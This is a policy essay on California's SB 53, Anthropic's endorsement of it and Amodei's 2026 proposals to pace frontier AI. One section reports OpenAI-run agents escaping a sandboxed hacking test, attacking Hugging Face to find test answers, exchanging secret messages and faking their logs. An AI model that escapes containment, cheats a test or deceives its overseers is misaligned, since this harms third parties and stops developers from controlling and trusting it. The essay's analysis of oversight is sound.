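| Risk assessments of internal models | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Some of those categories now did |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Unprotected |

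Anthropic endorsed the narrowed version of the bill on 8 September, three days after the latest amendments. Its announcement mentions the confidential summaries. Anthropic said it would prefer a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. It liked the bill's reliance on disclosure and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, although even the July 2024 version of SB 1047 had let developers choose their own tests. Its main argument was that, as models became more powerful, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals, and that a legal duty to disclose would reduce that temptation.

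Anthropic also wanted three improvements. It said that the compute threshold could miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

Assembly staff attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns", linked none of them to Anthropic, and listed the company among the bill's supporters. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames lobbying by the tech industry in general. One cut does match Anthropic's 2024 request that SB 1047 protect only developers' own employees as whistleblowers. But legislators also simplified the disclosures and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope, both of which went against what Anthropic was asking for in 2025.

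Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. That doesn't show that Anthropic chose the $500 million threshold, since its own proposal for a federal law that July had suggested about $100 million.

### Transparency without liability

Of the three elements Anthropic called essential in August 2024, SB 53 handles transparency reasonably well and limits collateral damage through its exemptions, but it does much less to create incentives for effective safety practices.

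The law resembles the deterrence model that Anthropic proposed for SB 1047, but it leaves out the liability for companies whose substandard plans contribute to a catastrophe, which Anthropic had relied on to make the plans good. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did not repeat its 2024 warning that transparency alone would let companies publish very weak plans, and none of the three improvements it suggested would have solved that problem. More detail about tests, for example, would make a weak plan easier to recognise but would not make the company liable for it.

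SB 53 goes beyond transparency, because a company that breaks its own plan can be fined. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and a published plan could be useful evidence in a lawsuit. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the realistic alternative may have been no law at all. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said he had worked hard with Newsom on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. Anthropic had good reasons to prefer this law to nothing, but the law lacked a part that Anthropic had considered essential a year earlier.

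### A framework the company can rewrite

A large developer must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

SB 53 lets a company abandon a safety commitment if it publishes a justification. For example, a company might have promised that outside experts will test every model before release, but now a rival is about to overtake it. If it skips the tests, it breaks its framework and risks a fine of up to $1 million. If it deletes the promise first, it can release the model without breaking the framework and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the law ensures companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly", which is accurate because they must disclose the change.

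SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic described the framework on 19 December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying. The RSP remains voluntary, so the law did not require Anthropic to follow the policy it rewrote in February 2026, when it gave up most of its promise to pause. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is broader, and could still apply if Anthropic misdescribed how it manages catastrophic risk under the RSP.

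One argument for keeping two documents is that a company that could be fined for every missed target would probably set easier ones, while a voluntary policy lets it aim higher than the law requires. But the state is then least able to enforce the company's most ambitious promises. In its September endorsement, Anthropic cited the RSP as an example of the practices that SB 53 would formalise.

Even a binding framework can be hard to enforce if the company's wording is unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said this required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the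 wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the model's safety report that high cybersecurity risk alone did not trigger the safeguards. A court might not accept that clarification, but the dispute shows how much a developer gains from writing its own rules. Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability programme that month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

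### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the opposite complaint in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to bend regulation to its own interests, which he called a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption to protect start-ups. He said harming them would make no business sense because many are Anthropic's customers. He also repeated that he preferred a uniform federal standard.

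Because of the exemption, much of Sacks's charge does not hold for SB 53. A start-up that has never trained a model above the compute threshold has no duties under the law. One that has trained such a model but has less than $500 million in revenue must publish a basic report about each model, report serious incidents and respect the whistleblower rules. California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations in fact complained that the bill ignored small developers whose models might be dangerous, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek.

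A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise things it already did, so complying required little extra work from it and may have required more from some competitors. But the competitors with the heaviest duties are other very large companies. Anthropic also asked for stricter disclosure than it got, though a company trying to burden its rivals might do the same. The better argument against capture is that SB 53 gives Anthropic no licence, subsidy or protected market, and any rival can comply by publishing a plan and keeping to it.

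### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

The law's main reporting duty did not cover the most prominent AI incident of its first year. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. According to KQED, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in a closed network with the usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch software from outside. They used the flaw to move between machines until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its testing.

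According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of model weights and the other from a loss of control. OpenAI plainly lost control, but the attack is not known to have injured anyone. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

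The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes such behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED takes this to exclude OpenAI's test. That reading is disputable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and faking logs to mislead OpenAI is a different behaviour. In 2025 legislators also limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which may have mattered too.

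Even a reportable incident would have gone to the state in confidence. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents in which systems from Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' live systems without permission. Both companies disclosed the incidents, though the law did not require them to.

Wiener's view of SB 53, his own compromise, seems to have changed. In July he told KQED that he still considered it strong, though unfinished. After the August hearing he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The text of SB 1047 supports him to a fair extent. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which included a model acting autonomously without being asked if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said that SB 1047 could also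 have led to compulsory audits and extra measures against loss of control. It is unclear whether auditors would have found the flaw in OpenAI's network. Outside researchers investigated afterwards, but they needed OpenAI's permission and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revives parts of the bill he had vetoed. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, but by August it wanted California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

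The Attorney General had to get his information in other ways. Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give him details of all the incidents. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports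 that Bonta wants a court to impose penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. California had other laws to use after the attack, but with a broader reporting duty the state might have learned about some of the earlier incidents in time to act.

The main case for SB 53 is that it produces evidence for better laws later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law on these grounds as a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also says California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, had helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, and Anthropic later announced him as its Chief Global Affairs Officer.

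The state may have little evidence of its own at first. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual anonymised summaries of the incidents it reviews, but it can only require reports of incidents that meet the law's definition. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

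## Amodei on pausing and slowing AI development

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Amodei did not believe anyone could stop AI development or slow it much. By the end of November, he wanted Congress to slow it by law, and Anthropic had put off training its next model. He still opposes a pause by the United States alone, but in December he said a pause that included China was worth attempting.

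### Four arguments against a pause

Amodei has spread his arguments against pausing over several essays, and they count against different kinds of pause.

The Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the idea made little sense then, because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares slowing down to align those models with their makers' intentions to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but legislators could have used a slower start from 2023. Amodei himself complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses", his phrase for millions of AI copies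 that outthink Nobel laureates.

When discussing a pause, Amodei most often raises the problem of authoritarian states, above all China. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so almost as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". In its scenarios for the US and China in 2028, Anthropic makes the related argument that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules and norms.

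A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and the delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Amodei's last argument is that nobody could enforce a pause. In January he saw no "meaningful enforcement mechanism", and in September he still warned that compliance would be hard to verify. This problem is separate from the rivalry with China, because even if China signed an agreement to stop, the United States would need a way to know whether it had stopped.

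### From disclosure to compulsory testing

In January Amodei saw a path to "slight moderation" in AI development. The democracies would deny their rivals chips and chip-making equipment, which might hold those rivals back for a few years at most, and would then spend part of that lead on building AI more carefully. At home he wanted limited rules until there was evidence for stronger ones. He warned that Anthropic, in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, had repeatedly drawn lines that seemed important in advance but looked silly later. Anthropic replaced the policy a month afterwards.

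By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence of the risks to justify binding regulation. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that transparency laws such as SB 53 had been right while the risks were unclear, but that AI now needed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only if the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

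This is a form of pre-harm enforcement, which Anthropic had asked California to cut back in SB 1047. Amodei can claim some consistency, because Anthropic guessed in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, and he asked for mandatory testing a little under two years later. Still, a government that can stop a release has more power than SB 1047 would have given California, whose Attorney General would have had to go to court.

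The June proposals covered releases and barely addressed the speed of development. Amodei acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and would then need stricter rules, but he did not want to act before the evidence justified it. Anthropic was already exploring a stricter approach. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company published a report proposing that the leading AI laboratories coordinate to slow or pause frontier training, under strict limitations. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein calls what Anthropic was urging on its rivals "an unprecedented regime of AI arms control" and thinks it may be imperative but will be hard to achieve.

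### The September plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, taking the title from an open letter that 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed in July. He gave two reasons for slowing AI development.

AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. This was the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human guidance, and Amodei feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His other concern was the attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of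 damage.

Neither reason makes authoritarian states more likely to stop. Amodei had decided that the danger now justified a slowdown, even though he had not answered his January objection. He also insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

His plan had three steps:

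1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

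Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, which make a slowdown easier to verify but do not slow development themselves. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, calls this the first time a laboratory has promised unilateral measures, though modest ones. However, Anthropic had already made a unilateral promise to pause in 2023, and that promise went much further. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei's essay.

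### Five principles for legislation

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for a federal law. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quote most of the details.

1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
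2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company must admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Pacing: models that reach certain capability thresholds cannot go into training or use unless safety and security have improved to match.

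The government could also block internal training and use, whereas in June Amodei had asked only for it to have power over releases. The pacing principle would legally require every company to follow something close to the conditional pause that Anthropic had dropped from its own policy in February. Williams and Freund had argued at the time that Anthropic's reasoning led to such a requirement.

Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas. In 2025, he had been willing to let a federal transparency standard override state laws. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the regulations, but he rejects the idea that liability alone is enough. In July 2024, Anthropic had proposed relying mostly on liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier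 Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on preemption and liability.

Even so, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 policy had tied a pause to test results that outsiders could at least ask about.

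### What Anthropic slowed down

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data.

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Ortutay and Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Johnson, Eadicicco and Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed or paused a release. The passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is about pretraining. Starting pretraining late will probably delay the new model's release too, but it does not stop Anthropic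 from releasing models it has already trained.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights before training the next generation. According to Johnson, Amodei could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay made little difference to Anthropic because it had just finished a round of pretraining and would use the computers for later stages of training instead. Another replied that such a public sham would probably produce a whistleblower. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to do the company much harm.

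Anthropic also adopted a short version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time each measure would gain. Their figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

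| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, from January 2027, for every model improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

They estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they suspect this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead over OpenAI in six weeks while the date when the world has to deal with dangerous AI hardly changes.

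### A pause that includes China

On 6 December Amodei went a little further in a post quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low", but added that "we should try". He thought such a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. He considered it more realistic that the democracies would hold China back through security measures and export controls, while China limited its own AI because it threatened Communist Party rule.

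Six days earlier he had called a pause both undesirable and infeasible. His main reason for thinking it undesirable would disappear if China stopped too, but a pause would still delay the benefits of AI, and it might not be achievable. Reuters does not mention verification as a condition of his support, although he had raised the problem in September and would presumably want some proof that China had stopped.

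### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that the "Race to the Top" will spread these measures to rivals. To encourage this, he asks the many recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that a leading company can influence others more strongly, but that by being ahead it also speeds up the whole field.

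Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story, but notes that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. His main objection is that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate". He argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to copy its safety practices, and that it could set a good example from second place.

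The best recent evidence for Amodei's position is that he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and by the end of November the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. But Mowshowitz's point is about how much safety the world needs, and companies can copy one another faithfully without reaching that level. On Lifland's figures, the world might gain a few weeks if every company adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait.

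### The case for stopping

Lifland and his colleagues want to "pause AI R&D as soon as possible". Under their plan, the United States would pause first, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while they expect to need many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

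The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants Anthropic to stop AI development regardless of what anyone else does. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, and answered, "You need to stop the car!" After the November essay, he revised that speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control, and no progress happens during the waiting periods, the 14-day rule delays the loss of control by 84 days (6 × 14). Lifland's estimate is lower, probably because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid it.

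RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why Anthropic might refuse to stop. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing. But Anthropic's example might persuade the others to stop. If a general halt would raise the chance to 95%, stopping first becomes the better choice once it has more than about a 57% chance of persuading everyone else to stop (0.57 × 95% + 0.43 × 60% ≈ 80%). These percentages only illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Häggström would reject the calculation anyway, since he thinks the duty to stop does not depend on what rivals do.

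### The case against slowing down

Other critics doubt that AI poses a danger worth slowing down for. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes the July letter as reviving "2023-vintage fears of an out-of-control AGI" (artificial general intelligence). On that view, a slowdown gives up benefits to prevent an imaginary disaster. The Hugging Face attack makes that position harder to defend than it was in 2023, though one attack that injured nobody does not prove that a catastrophe is near.

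Others worry about losing America's lead. In July Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than 100 companies signed the letter, in which he argues that an open ecosystem is vital to American leadership. A government that could block powerful models would presumably block some open ones, so his argument bears on pacing, though he was not writing about it. Critics can also cite Anthropic, which says in its scenarios for 2028 that the democracies' task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". A slowdown in the democracies alone would use up some of that advantage.

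### Which arguments also count against pacing?

If Amodei is right that current models are a "gold mine" for alignment research, the objection that developers would waste the extra time no longer applies. They would still waste it if they slowed their releases but kept most of their researchers on capabilities.

Pacing AI development delays its benefits, though by less than a long pause would. Some of that delay may be recoverable. Amodei wrote in June that new drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and that regulators could shorten this by accepting AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. If this saved a year, it might offset a one-year delay in AI development for patients waiting for the first AI-designed drugs.

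The rivalry with China is a bigger problem for him. He says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, but he wants an extra year or two for safety. A country that is nine months ahead and slows down by a year ends up three months behind, unless its rival also slows down. A slowdown as long as he wants therefore depends on holding China back, and Mowshowitz notes that the November essay supports three bills for that purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. This position is close to the "slight moderation" of January, but the slowdown is larger and depends on the same controls.

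Pacing may be harder to verify than a pause. If a country stopped all its large training runs, its rivals might notice idle data centres, but they could not see from outside whether engineers had used a new model for capabilities research on the tenth day or the fifteenth. Lifland adds that, given the current science of risk assessment, deciding whether a model is safe enough to train or release will involve contested judgements. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Embedded evaluators could check that American companies observed a waiting period. China would have to let similar evaluators into its laboratories, and it might find a complete halt easier to accept.
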